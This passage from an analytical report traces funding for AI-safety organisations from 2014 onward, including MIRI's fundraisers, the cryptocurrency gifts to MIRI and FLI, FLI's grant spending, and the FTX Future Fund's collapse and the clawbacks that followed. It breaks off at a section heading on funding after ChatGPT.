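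| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to FLI | $0.2M | $2.1M | $3.3M | $2.3M | $2.7M | $2.4M | $0.5M |

The filings don't name donors, but the pattern fits a large pledge paid in instalments that then ended. Contributions from 2015 to 2019 totalled $12.8 million. If that includes all of Musk's gift and Open Philanthropy's grant, everyone else gave about $1.6 million over those five years.

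With 2014 as the earlier level and 2016 as the peak, FLI's retained share was 0.71 in 2019 and 0.09 in 2020. In 2019 FLI was probably still relying on money promised in January 2015, so anyone who measured the share that year would have mistaken this for lasting support. The earlier level is not very meaningful because 2014 was FLI's first year, but a higher one would only lower the 2020 figure.

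There is no sign that Musk renewed the gift. Smaller donations might not be visible in the filings, but a second $10 million would be, unless it arrived after 2020. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page describes him only as the source of seed funding for its first grant programme, and says that FLI now refuses money from AI companies, including his own. Musk continued to fund AI as an early backer of OpenAI. FLI could not replace his money at the same scale until Vitalik Buterin's cryptocurrency gift in 2021.

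### MIRI's fundraisers

MIRI's fundraising appeals are a better guide to how the attention affected ordinary donors. Before the wave, MIRI depended on a handful of people. Its *2013 in Review* (2014) lists about $1.66 million raised in the year from March 2013, 53% of it from Jed McCaleb, the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. McCaleb's share was $525,000, given in the cryptocurrency XRP.

| Drive | Raised | Donors | Matching money from major donors |
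|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2013 | $400,000 | "dozens" | half of the total |
| Summer 2014 | over $400,000 | over 100 | yes |
| Winter 2014 | $200,000 | over 80 | yes |
| Summer 2015 | $631,957 | 263 | no |
| Winter 2015 | $351,298 | 175 | some, unannounced |
| Autumn 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | none announced |

MIRI's winter 2014 fundraiser, reported in its *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015), came several months after *Superintelligence* was published but raised less than usual. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), winter fundraisers had raised an average of $250,000 over the previous five years, and summer ones $340,000. Donations to MIRI's fundraisers increased substantially only in summer 2015, after the conference, the letter and Musk's gift.

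Part of that increase may come from a change in how MIRI asked for money. The earlier drives were matching challenges, which ended when the matching money ran out. In winter 2013, donors reached the limit three weeks early, and MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) directed undecided donors to a sister organisation. The earlier totals therefore don't show how much donors would have given without a limit.

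For MIRI's summer 2015 fundraiser, Soares dropped donation matching and set five targets, from $250,000 to $6 million. With $500,000 MIRI could grow to ten core researchers, and with $6 million it could start building a second research team. He argued for giving now because the new interest in AI risk might fade within a few years. The fundraiser was MIRI's largest up to that point, but it raised less than half of its third target of $1.5 million.

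MIRI's budget grew from $950,000 in 2014 to $1.65 million in 2015 and about $1.75 million in 2016. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) credits *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference with the growing interest that encouraged MIRI to expand faster. Its autumn 2016 fundraiser was its second-largest ever but missed its $750,000 goal by about $160,000. Donors made up the difference in November and December.

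### How much of the rise remained?

MIRI's retained share one year after the peak could be 0.85 or zero, depending on what one compares. Set against the summer 2015 drive, with the average summer drive as the earlier level, the 2016 drive gives:

(589,248 − 340,000) ÷ (631,957 − 340,000) = 0.85

But MIRI ran two drives in 2015 and only one in 2016. The two 2015 drives raised $983,255 together, and an average summer and winter add up to $590,000. On a yearly basis the calculation becomes:

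(589,248 − 590,000) ÷ (983,255 − 590,000) = −0.002

This is too harsh, because MIRI had asked people who usually gave in December to pledge early or to give outside the drive. Counting the later gifts that brought the total to $750,000 raises the retained share to 0.41. That is probably the fairest of the three figures, but it is still sensitive to individual gifts. One extra gift of $50,000 in 2016 would have raised it by 0.13, and MIRI mentioned during the drive that a few regular donors were giving less than usual, so a decision by two or three people could look like a change in public concern.

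MIRI's total income is also hard to interpret. MIRI first reported its 2015 income as about $1.3 million, and later as about $1.6 million. The later figure is about 60% above its five-year average of $1 million, but slightly below what it raised in the year from March 2013, when McCaleb's XRP boosted its income. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. Including that grant would push the retained share above 1 without showing that any of the new donors had stayed. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) reports that the 2017 drive passed its highest target. By then, however, a cryptocurrency boom had made some of MIRI's supporters much richer.

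### New donors or one rich one?

MIRI raised more in 2015 mainly because more people gave. The number of donors rose from just over 100 in summer 2014 to 263 in summer 2015, while the total raised grew by a little over half. The average gift in summer 2015 was about $2,400, compared with up to $4,000 a year earlier if matching money is included. In 2016, 251 donors gave an average of about $2,350.

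It is much less clear that these people came because of the headlines. When MIRI asked roughly 35 of its larger donors in 2013 how they had found it, 21 named blog posts by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. MIRI had found it very hard to win donors who weren't already familiar with effective altruism or existential risk, so its policy was to introduce newcomers to those communities before asking them for money. Soares posted the 2015 appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum and closed by thanking readers for being effective altruists. The new donors could have been effective altruists giving to MIRI for the first time, perhaps because the conference had made it look more respectable. The announcements for 2015 and 2016 don't separate new donors from returning ones.

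Musk's pledge was far larger than the surge in small donations. MIRI's two drives in 2015 raised about $393,000 more than an average year's, and Musk pledged 25 times that amount. Some of his money also reached MIRI, which received about $170,000 in FLI grants in 2015. The wave's main financial effect was therefore that a letter from experts persuaded one very wealthy man, who was already worried, to give. The extra small donations would not have paid for the Oxford and Cambridge centre.

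### Public awareness without public funding

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), written before the Puerto Rico conference, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard called public funding for research the "obvious next step" after public awareness of AI's dangers. This was more a hope than a forecast. He named MIRI as the most important source of both money and research on the general problem, and said that his own work depended on his pension.

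Awareness grew quickly, and the money that followed was private. Horvitz, an AI researcher at Microsoft, provided the initial funding for a 100-year Stanford programme on the effects of AI. Musk and Open Philanthropy paid for the FLI grants, which Francesca Rossi, one of the recipients, said filled a gap in international funding programmes. In August 2016, *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* still urged research agencies to fund work on the ethical, policy and safety questions raised by AI. It describes American researchers doing socially useful work in their own time or on the few grants available, while many others relied on military and intelligence funding. The paper suggests that two years of publicity had not produced the public funding Hibbard wanted, though it was arguing for funding and did not survey government budgets.

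Researchers' interest outlasted the donations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams applied to the second competition and together asked for $47 million, more than 23 times what FLI had to give. The proposals can't all have been good, and applicants often ask for more than they need. Even so, the wave had increased demand for grants more than it had increased lasting funding.

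## Cryptocurrency gifts in 2017 and 2021

MIRI raised $2,504,625 in its December 2017 fundraising drive, near the peak of a cryptocurrency boom. That was twice the drive's highest target and more than four times what the autumn 2016 drive had raised. MIRI received 66% of the money in cryptocurrency, mainly bitcoin and ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Buterin gave ether worth $763,970 near the end of the drive.

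Buterin's gift, Christian Calderon's $367,575 in bitcoin and a $300,000 match from three professional poker players made up 57% of the total. About two thirds of the 358 donors gave less than $500 each.

### How much did prices matter?

About $1.65 million of this was cryptocurrency and about $850,000 was ordinary money. The whole 2016 drive raised $589,248, so cryptocurrency accounts for at most 86% of the rise, and other gifts grew by at least 45%. Growing interest in AI may have contributed to the increase in other gifts, but so may the poker players' matching offer and MIRI's plan to hire about ten research staff.

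MIRI took in $5,849,500 in 2017, compared with roughly $2.3 million in 2016. Cryptocurrency made up about 42% of the 2017 total and included $1.01 million in ether from an anonymous investor. Open Philanthropy also raised its yearly payment from $500,000 to $1.25 million. The number of donors grew by 38%, to 745, but around 90% of the extra money came from cryptocurrency investors who had become richer and from Open Philanthropy's larger payment. All other sources added perhaps $350,000.

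The next two drives show what happened after prices fell. The retained shares use the 2016 drive as the earlier level.

| Drive | Raised | Donors | In cryptocurrency | Other gifts | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $589,248 | 251 | not reported | not reported | earlier level |
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | about $1.65M | about $0.85M | peak |
| 2018 | $951,817 | 348 | about $0.06M | about $0.89M | 0.19 |
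| 2019 | $601,120 | 259 | not reported | not reported | 0.01 |

Almost as many people gave to MIRI in 2018 as in 2017, but they gave 62% less. Gifts in ordinary money rose slightly, so the entire fall came from cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributes this to much lower cryptocurrency prices. The donor count may be slightly inflated, because one matching campaign that year rewarded charities for the number of their donors as well as the amount given. MIRI's supporters worked out the formula, made 64 qualifying donations and won more than 91% of the matching money.

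Cryptocurrency prices explain much less of the second fall. The 2019 drive raised $351,000 less than the 2018 drive, which had received only about $57,000 in cryptocurrency, so a drop in those gifts could account for at most about $57,000 of the difference. In MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*, the low price of ether is first on a list of eight possible reasons for the fall, and some donors had told MIRI that they were waiting for a better price before giving again. This helps explain why cryptocurrency gifts did not return to their 2017 level.

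The loss of matching money probably mattered more. The poker players' campaign had provided $229,000 in 2018, equal to about two thirds of the later drop. In 2019 MIRI had no equivalent and received no gift above $100,000. Some donors objected to MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private, or felt they could no longer judge the work. MIRI had also been advising supporters to give sooner, which may have moved some donations from 2019 into the two years before. If so, part of the 2017 spike was money that MIRI would have received anyway.

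MIRI's total income held up much better than its fundraisers. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) puts this income at just over $5.1 million, a retained share of about 0.79. It included $1.4 million from Open Philanthropy, $529,000 recommended by the Long-Term Future Fund and $1.02 million from a second anonymous ether investor. Without the ether investor, the retained share would have been about 0.50. Some cryptocurrency holders keep giving after prices fall, and someone who bought early may still be very rich after a crash.

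### Turning a windfall into a budget

MIRI (2017) based its fundraising targets on an 18-month runway, up from 12 months. It left large surprise gifts out of its forecasts, calling it "unwise to bank on unpredictable windfalls". It planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019.

After the windfall, MIRI spent $3.75 million in 2018, up from just under $2.1 million in 2017. The extra money went to recruitment workshops, better-paid internships, raises for underpaid staff and a new office. The office cost about $300,000 more than planned, partly because MIRI paid to secure the space before it was ready to move in. MIRI wanted ten new research staff by the end of 2019, but by that spring it had three and expected six to eight.

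MIRI said two years of large donations had helped it double its research team. The larger team meant a much bigger payroll, but the annual fundraiser was back at its 2016 level. MIRI started 2020 with enough cash to last 1.2 to 1.4 years, which was comfortable but below its own target.

### The MKR gift and its spending limit

A gift during the 2021 boom had better protection against this problem. The anonymous investor who had given $1.01 million in ether in 2017 gave MIRI 3,001 MKR tokens. Holders of this token vote on how to run MakerDAO, which issues a cryptocurrency designed to keep a stable price. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* reports that MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of this per year from 2021 to 2024, and the rest from 2025.

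| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift counted when received | $15.6M | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Newly available to spend | $2.5M | $2.5M | $2.5M | $2.5M | $5.6M |

MIRI could spend the same amount from the gift in each of the first four years. Its income figures alone don't reflect this, because they show a spike in 2021 and a retained share of zero a year later.

In May 2021 Buterin gave MIRI another 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159. MIRI mentioned no time limit on this gift. Together the two gifts came to almost $20 million.

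MIRI's yearly spending between 2019 and 2024 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, so the two gifts equalled between 2.6 and 3.7 years of costs. The MKR money could cover between 32% and 46% of each year's spending, so over four years MIRI needed between $11.6 million and $20.8 million from other sources. Buterin's ether and a grant of about $7.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020 came to $12.1 million, which would have been enough at the lower level of spending but not at the higher one. Some of the grant presumably paid for 2020. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* confirms that these reserves allowed MIRI to go without a public fundraiser from 2019 until 2025.

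By selling the tokens, MIRI made sure that a later crash couldn't reduce its budget. If it had kept them and their price had fallen by 80%, they would have been worth $3.1 million, little more than one year's allowance. The spending limit stopped MIRI from hiring too many people in 2021 and having to dismiss them in 2023, but it also meant that MIRI couldn't have used the locked money for an unusually good opportunity in 2022.

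Both donors gave large sums during the 2017 and 2021 booms. Under a measure of donor retention that looks only one year ahead, they could easily have been counted as lost in 2018. It may make more sense to judge this kind of donor over a full rise and fall in prices, though two people are a small sample.

### How FLI came to own Shiba Inu tokens

Buterin's gift to FLI in the same year was much larger and came about almost by accident. Shiba Inu (SHIB) is a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and has little use beyond speculation. Its creator sent Buterin half of the supply, about 500 trillion tokens, without being asked. According to U.Today's *Vitalik Buterin Unveils What He Did With 500 Trillion SHIB*, Buterin believes the makers of such coins wanted to advertise that he owned half the supply.

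The price then shot up, and Buterin's meme coins were worth more than $1 billion on paper. He expected the bubble to burst quickly. He sold what he could for ether and gave the proceeds to charity, destroyed about 410 trillion SHIB, and divided the remaining tokens between FLI and CryptoRelief, a medical relief fund in India. He thought FLI could sell its half for $10 million to $25 million.

FLI recorded the gift at $665.8 million, based on the market price of SHIB. But few people were trading SHIB, so selling a large amount would push the price down. FLI's tax filings, collected by ProPublica, show losses of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90.0 million in 2022. If all of these losses came from the gift, FLI got about $452 million for it. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that Buterin puts the amount at around $500 million.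 By either estimate, FLI lost between a quarter and a third of the recorded value but received at least 18 times what Buterin had expected.

This funding did not depend on the public becoming more worried about AI. People bought SHIB because they hoped its price would rise, and their money ended up at an AI existential-risk organisation because SHIB's creator had picked Buterin for a publicity stunt. Buterin's interest in existential risk also mattered, since he could have given everything to CryptoRelief.

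### Where FLI's money went

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme funded by Buterin's gift. By the end of 2022 it had transferred most of the money to other entities.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $0.5M | $670.5M | $0.02M | $4.9M | $21.1M | $45.2M |
| Grants to other organisations | not separated | not separated | $372.7M | $9.2M | $7.3M | $26.7M |
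| Other spending | not separated | not separated | $6.3M | $7.1M | $10.1M | $19.5M |
| Total spending | $0.5M | $16.1M | $379.0M | $16.3M | $17.4M | $46.2M |
| Net assets at year's end | $2.4M | $537.1M | $11.6M | $1.2M | $5.1M | $4.3M |

The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* reports $372.7 million in grants for 2022 but does not name the recipients. This is more than three times what the main funders of AI safety gave combined in 2024. However, probably little of it reached researchers or campaigners in 2022, as much of it seems to have gone to related organisations for later use.

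One of these is the Lightcone Foundation, which is separate from Lightcone Infrastructure. Kindora, an online database of grantmakers, lists a $162.6 million grant from FLI to establish the foundation. Kindora dates the grant to 2025, which must be wrong because FLI's grants that year totalled only $26.7 million. The amount would fit 2022. Another related body, the Future of Life Foundation, received $25 million in 2022, according to Cause IQ, which doesn't identify the donor. If FLI made both grants, they account for half of the $372.7 million.

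The Lightcone Foundation has since sent money back to FLI. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that the foundation provided $45.2 million, nearly all of FLI's income, and that FLI's executive director sits on the foundation's board. FLI also says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment. Since FLI had only $4.3 million at the end of 2025, the endowment must be held elsewhere, most likely at the Lightcone Foundation.

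Adding FLI's contributions for 2021 and 2025 therefore probably counts some of Buterin's money twice. The retained share is also misleading here. With 2020 as the earlier level, it was just below zero in 2022 and only 0.07 in 2025, even though FLI spent almost 100 times as much in 2025 as in 2020.

FLI spent about $102 million from 2021 to 2025, excluding the 2022 grants, which is roughly a fifth of what Buterin says the tokens sold for. Its related organisations may have separately spent additional money.

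### Buterin's objections

In 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI's political work. He says FLI had won him over with a plan that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and better public reasoning, but later shifted towards cultural and political campaigns. By his account, FLI justified the change by saying that the situation had changed since 2021 because artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as humans at most tasks) was approaching, and that someone had to counter the AI companies' lobbying money.

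Buterin worries that large, well-funded political campaigns could "solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile". For example, governments might ban open-source AI or put one approved company in charge. He prefers defensive technology, and has recently committed about $40 million of his own money to secure hardware and related research.

FLI's accounts support his description of the change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements*, its spending on marketing and communications rose from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024. It then rose to $5.8 million in 2025. FLI still spent more than four times as much on grants that year, and the accounts don't show how many of those grants paid for political work.

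Buterin has no power to change this. FLI describes the gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. That independence helps an organisation respond to events, and AI in 2026 is very different from AI in 2021. But a donor who cares about how a gift is used five years later needs to set conditions at the start. Conditions like the MKR donor's would not have helped, since they limited only when MIRI could spend the money.

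### Whether to spend or save

MIRI and FLI both converted their tokens into more stable assets, though this was easier for MIRI. They differed more in how much money they could use. MIRI was already spending millions of dollars a year and had received enough to cover about three years of costs. FLI had spent $469,000 in 2020, so even $500 million was more than 1,000 times its annual spending. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes an organisation run largely by volunteers at the start of 2021, and FLI's wage bill for that year was under $200,000. Bordelon's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024) reported that FLI still had only about two dozen employees by March 2024.

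The main argument for spending quickly is that AI may become dangerous soon, in which case money left in an account does no good. Early grants can also pay to train people who later do research and train others. Reserves can discourage donors too. In 2017, MIRI told supporters that because it had enough money to operate for longer, that year might be a good time to fund other projects.

People who favour reserves argue that an organisation can waste a lot of money by growing too fast. Good researchers are hard to find, and many will be reluctant to leave a secure job for one that might disappear when the price of ether falls. Savings also let an organisation refuse a funder's demands and act on unexpected opportunities.

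The disagreement is partly about numbers. If the value of work on AI risk falls by 20% for each year of delay, a dollar spent four years from now does about 41% as much good as an equally well-spent dollar today (0.8⁴). Saving the dollar until then makes sense only if rushed spending now would do less than 41% as much good as careful spending now. Investment returns would raise that threshold somewhat. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should assume a decline steeper than 20%, and will usually want to spend sooner.

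For MIRI, a steady allowance was a reasonable compromise. FLI had a harder choice, because its gift was too large for the whole field. Ord estimated that all spending on AI risk in 2020 was $10 million to $50 million, so $500 million would have paid for at least ten years of spending at that rate. Nobody could have spent $500 million well in 2021, but FLI could probably have given outside groups more than it did in the first few years, when few other funders were interested. An extra $46 million might have doubled the field's funding in 2021, but when FLI spent that much in 2025, it was equivalent to about 9% of the total.

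## The FTX Future Fund and its collapse in 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt. In those months it became one of the largest funders of AI safety. It promised grants that it never paid, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers later demanded that many recipients return money.

Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, supported effective altruism and said he would give away most of his fortune. His wealth was mainly his stakes in FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda Research, so the Future Fund depended on one business in a volatile industry. Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan ran the fund, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Beckstead had come from Open Philanthropy, and MacAskill is a philosopher who helped start the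 effective altruism movement.

The FTX Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and said it could in principle spend up to $1 billion. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), it asked for projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, pandemic prevention, better institutions and several other causes.

### Three ways of choosing grants

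The fund wanted to learn how to give away very large sums, so it tried several methods at once. A three-week open call brought in more than 1,700 applications, and the staff funded 69. They had hoped that technology founders from outside effective altruism would propose new projects, but most of the promising applications came from people already in the movement or already working on these problems. The call also took about twice as much staff time as planned. One reader objected that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to develop a proposal, in which case the disappointing response is only weak evidence that such founders didn't exist.

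The fund also gave individual regrantors their own budgets. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* describes a first group of 21 people, most of whom had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to spend within about six months. By June there were more than 100 regrantors, and the fund had set aside over $100 million for them. Staff checked each proposed grant for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants, but more than half had made no grants by June.

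The staff chose the remaining 25 grants themselves, which made up more than half of the money. The largest were $15 million to Longview Philanthropy for its own grantmaking, about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and a $10 million investment in HelixNano, a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine.

FTX Future Fund published these totals in June 2022:

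| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | AI grants | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M |
| Open call | 69 | $26M | 15 | $5M |
| Staff | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M |
| Total | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M |

The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding. Nearly half of the grants were for less than $50,000, but together they came to only $2 million. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more came to $109 million.

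### How much went to AI safety?

Fortune (2022) reported that the fund had awarded $160 million by 1 September. That works out to about $38 million a month up to mid-June and about $11 million a month over the summer. Most of the summer grants were probably already in preparation, since the June update mentions another $25 million in likely grants.

These figures are for awards, and the total paid out must have been lower. When the staff resigned in November, they expected many promised grants to go unpaid.

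Estimates of the fund's AI grants range from $20 million to $32 million. The lower figure is the fund's own total up to mid-June. The higher figure, also used in the yearly totals since 2014, is an outside analyst's estimate for February to August, based on the fund's grant database. The later grants can't easily account for the whole difference. AI received 15% of the money up to June, and the same share of the $28 million awarded over the summer would add only about $4 million. AI would have needed more than 40% of the summer's awards to reach $32 million.

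That could have happened, but the analyst probably also used a broader definition of AI safety. For example, the fund did not classify its $2 million grant to Lightcone Infrastructure as an AI grant, although Lightcone runs a forum where people discuss AI risk. A range of $24 million to $32 million is reasonable for the period up to August.

A surviving copy of the public grant list from late July is incomplete, so it doesn't settle the matter. It has 112 entries worth about $91 million. Judging by their descriptions, 33 of these, worth $12.7 million, were for AI. The AI grants from the open call total $5.2 million, which matches the June figures well, but the list leaves out the single $5 million AI grant that staff chose and several million dollars from regrantors.

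Some press reports gave a much larger figure, saying that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, which did not add to nonprofits' income.

### When money seemed plentiful

In 2021 and 2022 many effective altruists believed that their movement had plenty of money and too few good projects to spend it on. When the Future Fund launched, one commenter asked what it could add, since Open Philanthropy already seemed to have more money than projects. The fund's staff replied that their views were very similar to Open Philanthropy's, but they hoped the open call and regranting would get new projects started.

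Some evidence supported this belief. Zvi Mowshowitz had struggled to find worthy applicants for SFF's money in 2021, and the Future Fund rejected 96% of the applications to its open call. Some of those applicants had asked for tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The staff admired the ambition, but they wanted projects that started small and grew once they had shown results.

People made career decisions based on this money. A regrantor who liked a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention recommended a $175,000 grant for the student to work on preventing pandemics. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down an offer from a law firm. More than 20 university students received between $3,000 and $20,000 for a summer of research or study, mostly in AI safety. These smaller grants were a cheap way to find out who was good at the work, provided that someone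 could fund the successful students afterwards.

Lightcone made a much more expensive bet, buying a hotel in Berkeley for $16.5 million and spending about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven, its conference venue. FTX never gave money directly for Lighthaven, but it encouraged Lightcone to "expand aggressively", as Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, recalls in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. He originally expected the venue to lose $1 million a year and planned to cover the loss with donations.

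People who believed money was plentiful confused how much donors wanted to give with whether they would still have it to give. Good projects may really have been scarce compared with what rich donors wanted to give in 2022, but an organisation that signed a lease or hired staff also needed to know whether those donors would still be rich in 2023. FTX was valued at $32 billion before it failed, but a private company's valuation isn't cash.

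### The week of the collapse

In early November 2022, reports about Alameda's weak finances led many FTX customers to withdraw their money. FTX could not pay them all because Alameda had used billions of dollars of customer deposits. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. In an open letter quoted by Fortune (2022), the team said it expected "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" and condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders. Bankman-Fried was later convicted of fraud.

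Grantees awaiting payment now had nobody to ask about it, since the staff who had approved their grants had left. Returning money was also difficult. Lightcone completed the hotel purchase on 4 November, after which a deposit FTX had provided was due to be returned. By Habryka's account, the company holding the deposit spent weeks trying to reach someone who could take it.

### Why charities had to return money

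A clawback is a legal demand by a bankrupt company's estate for the return of money the company paid out before it failed. US bankruptcy law lets the estate recover money the company gave away in the two years before it filed if the company meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received nothing of comparable value in return. A donor receives nothing of comparable value for a donation, so a charity may have to repay it even if the charity knew nothing of the fraud and spent the money as agreed.

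Every Future Fund grant was made within the two years before FTX's bankruptcy, so the estate could try to recover it. The estate's later lawsuit against Lightcone included a payment from March 2022, although some analysts had treated grants made before August 2022 as safe from recovery. They probably did so because a different rule, for payments to creditors, covers only the last 90 days before bankruptcy. A 1998 US law protects many ordinary donations by individuals, but not gifts from companies or gifts made to defraud creditors.

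Habryka considers the law unfair to charities and says several judges who had to rule against them have called for it to change. The case for clawbacks is that FTX's customers received nothing from the donations, while the charities at least got some of their work done. A much shorter time limit on clawbacks would also tempt the owners of a failing company to give what was left to their favourite causes.

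FTX's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By spring 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the independent examiner quoted in *FTX Examiner Report*. The lawyers decided that the smallest donations weren't worth the cost of recovering, but many people with grants below $50,000 still received letters. Someone who had already lived on such a grant for a year would have found it hard to repay.

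### What three recipients had to do

*Habryka's Quick takes* noted at the time that the American arm of Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that included the Centre for Effective Altruism, had asked the court to approve a settlement repaying all $22.5 million it had received from FTX in 2022. If the examiner's $70 million figure includes this settlement, one organisation accounts for nearly a third of the total.

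The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, received at least $6.5 million from FTX between May and September 2022. In October 2023, FTX asked the court for permission to demand the center's records of these payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*, from crypto.news, adds that FTX accused the center of ignoring requests to account for the payments voluntarily. FTX asked only for information, so the request doesn't show that the center had to repay anything.

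Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent or committed nearly all of it when FTX failed. On its lawyers' advice, it ignored some of the FTX estate's early letters, which Habryka now thinks was a mistake. It then offered between $700,000 and $900,000, but the estate rejected the offer and sued. Lightcone eventually returned about half of its FTX money (roughly $2 million) and spent another 15% (roughly $600,000) on legal fees. Habryka also spent most of his energy for a year on the case.

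### Who filled the gap

Open Philanthropy's lawyers followed the case and collected resources for affected charities. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million in general support, about 60% of the center's known funding from FTX. Open Philanthropy refused to pay for a Lightcone settlement. Habryka guessed that it was covering the Effective Ventures repayment. Someone replied to his post, saying only that the money for the repayment was already secured and that new donations would not go towards it.

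Jaan Tallinn and a fund connected with him gave Lightcone $1.7 million for its settlement, but much of this works like a loan. Tallinn withholds half of what SFF's panels recommend for Lightcone until the total withheld reaches $1.29 million, which will take $2.58 million in recommendations.

Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb each gave Lightcone $1 million in 2023, and two smaller donors added $150,000. Lightcone had replaced money from one cryptocurrency fortune with money from two others. Relying on two such donors was safer than relying on one, but a long slump in cryptocurrency prices could have hurt both.

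Across the field, SFF seems to have made up much of the loss. By the analyst's tally, it gave about $53 million to AI safety from 2019 to 2023, including $30 million in 2023. It had averaged less than $6 million a year over the previous four years. The increase of about $24 million equals three quarters of the Future Fund's estimated $32 million. Some of it would probably have come without the collapse, because interest in AI risk was already growing quickly. Most of the increase was gone by 2024, when SFF's AI grants fell to $13 million.

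Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million. It's hard to say how much of this was due to FTX. Part of the fall must come from the end of Lighthaven's construction, since Lightcone's other spending had averaged only about $2.3 million between 2020 and early 2023. Good Ventures also stopped supporting Lightcone in 2024. Lighthaven did better than Habryka had feared. In 2024 it took in $1.8 million against costs of $2.6 million, and he expected it to break even in 2025.

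The Future Fund never finished its regranting experiment, which it had planned to evaluate in October 2022. By August 2023, Manifund was using the same method, and its regrantors were making similar grants.

### Did the loss last?

Annual funding for AI safety recovered fairly soon. Open Philanthropy, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund gave about $80 million in 2023. The 2022 total, which included $32 million from FTX, was higher if these three funders gave more than $48 million that year. They may well have done so, and they gave no more in 2024 than in 2023, so funding could have stayed below its 2022 level for two years. All of the Future Fund's AI giving would have been about 6% of the annual total by 2025.

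The loss of expected funding was bigger. If the fund had kept giving 15% to AI, its planned range of $100 million to $1 billion a year would have meant $15 million to $150 million for AI safety. The upper figure is almost twice what the three main funders gave in 2023. Organisations that had planned for a field of that size had to abandon their plans, even if they had never received money from FTX.

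In the Future Fund, the field also lost its only new funder that could have grown to rival Open Philanthropy. The two funders had much the same outlook but made separate decisions, and the Future Fund's regrantors could back projects that Open Philanthropy had turned down or never seen.

### Depending on one fortune

A fall in the price of a donor's assets normally reduces only future gifts, but a donor's bankruptcy also puts past gifts at risk. Suppose a charity with no reserves spends $2 million a year and gets half of it from one company. If the company stops giving, the charity has $1 million for the next year. If the charity must also return half of last year's $1 million gift and spend another 15% of that gift on lawyers, as Lightcone did, it has $350,000.

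Paying every grant in full on approval would not have helped, because recipients would have had fewer broken promises but more money to give back. An endowment created in early 2022 would also have been open to clawback, since it was still inside the two-year limit. Bankman-Fried could have protected his grantees much better by selling part of his stake years earlier and giving away the proceeds, as long as the money was really his. Donors whose wealth is mostly shares in one AI company face a similar choice about when to sell, though a falling share price alone would not lead to clawbacks.

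Recipients had fewer options. Few charities can examine a private company's accounts, and professional investors had also trusted FTX. But any recipient could see that the money came from a single cryptocurrency business, and could have avoided taking on permanent costs that only this donor would cover. ProPublica, a news organisation also funded by Bankman-Fried's philanthropy, told its staff that it would use "other resources" to continue the funded work, which it could do because it had many other donors.

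The Future Fund's structure made this risk easy to overlook. More than 100 regrantors made decisions independently, and Longview was to distribute another $15 million at its own discretion. A small project with grants from three of these sources might have thought it had three funders, but all three would have failed on the same day.

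## Funding after ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023

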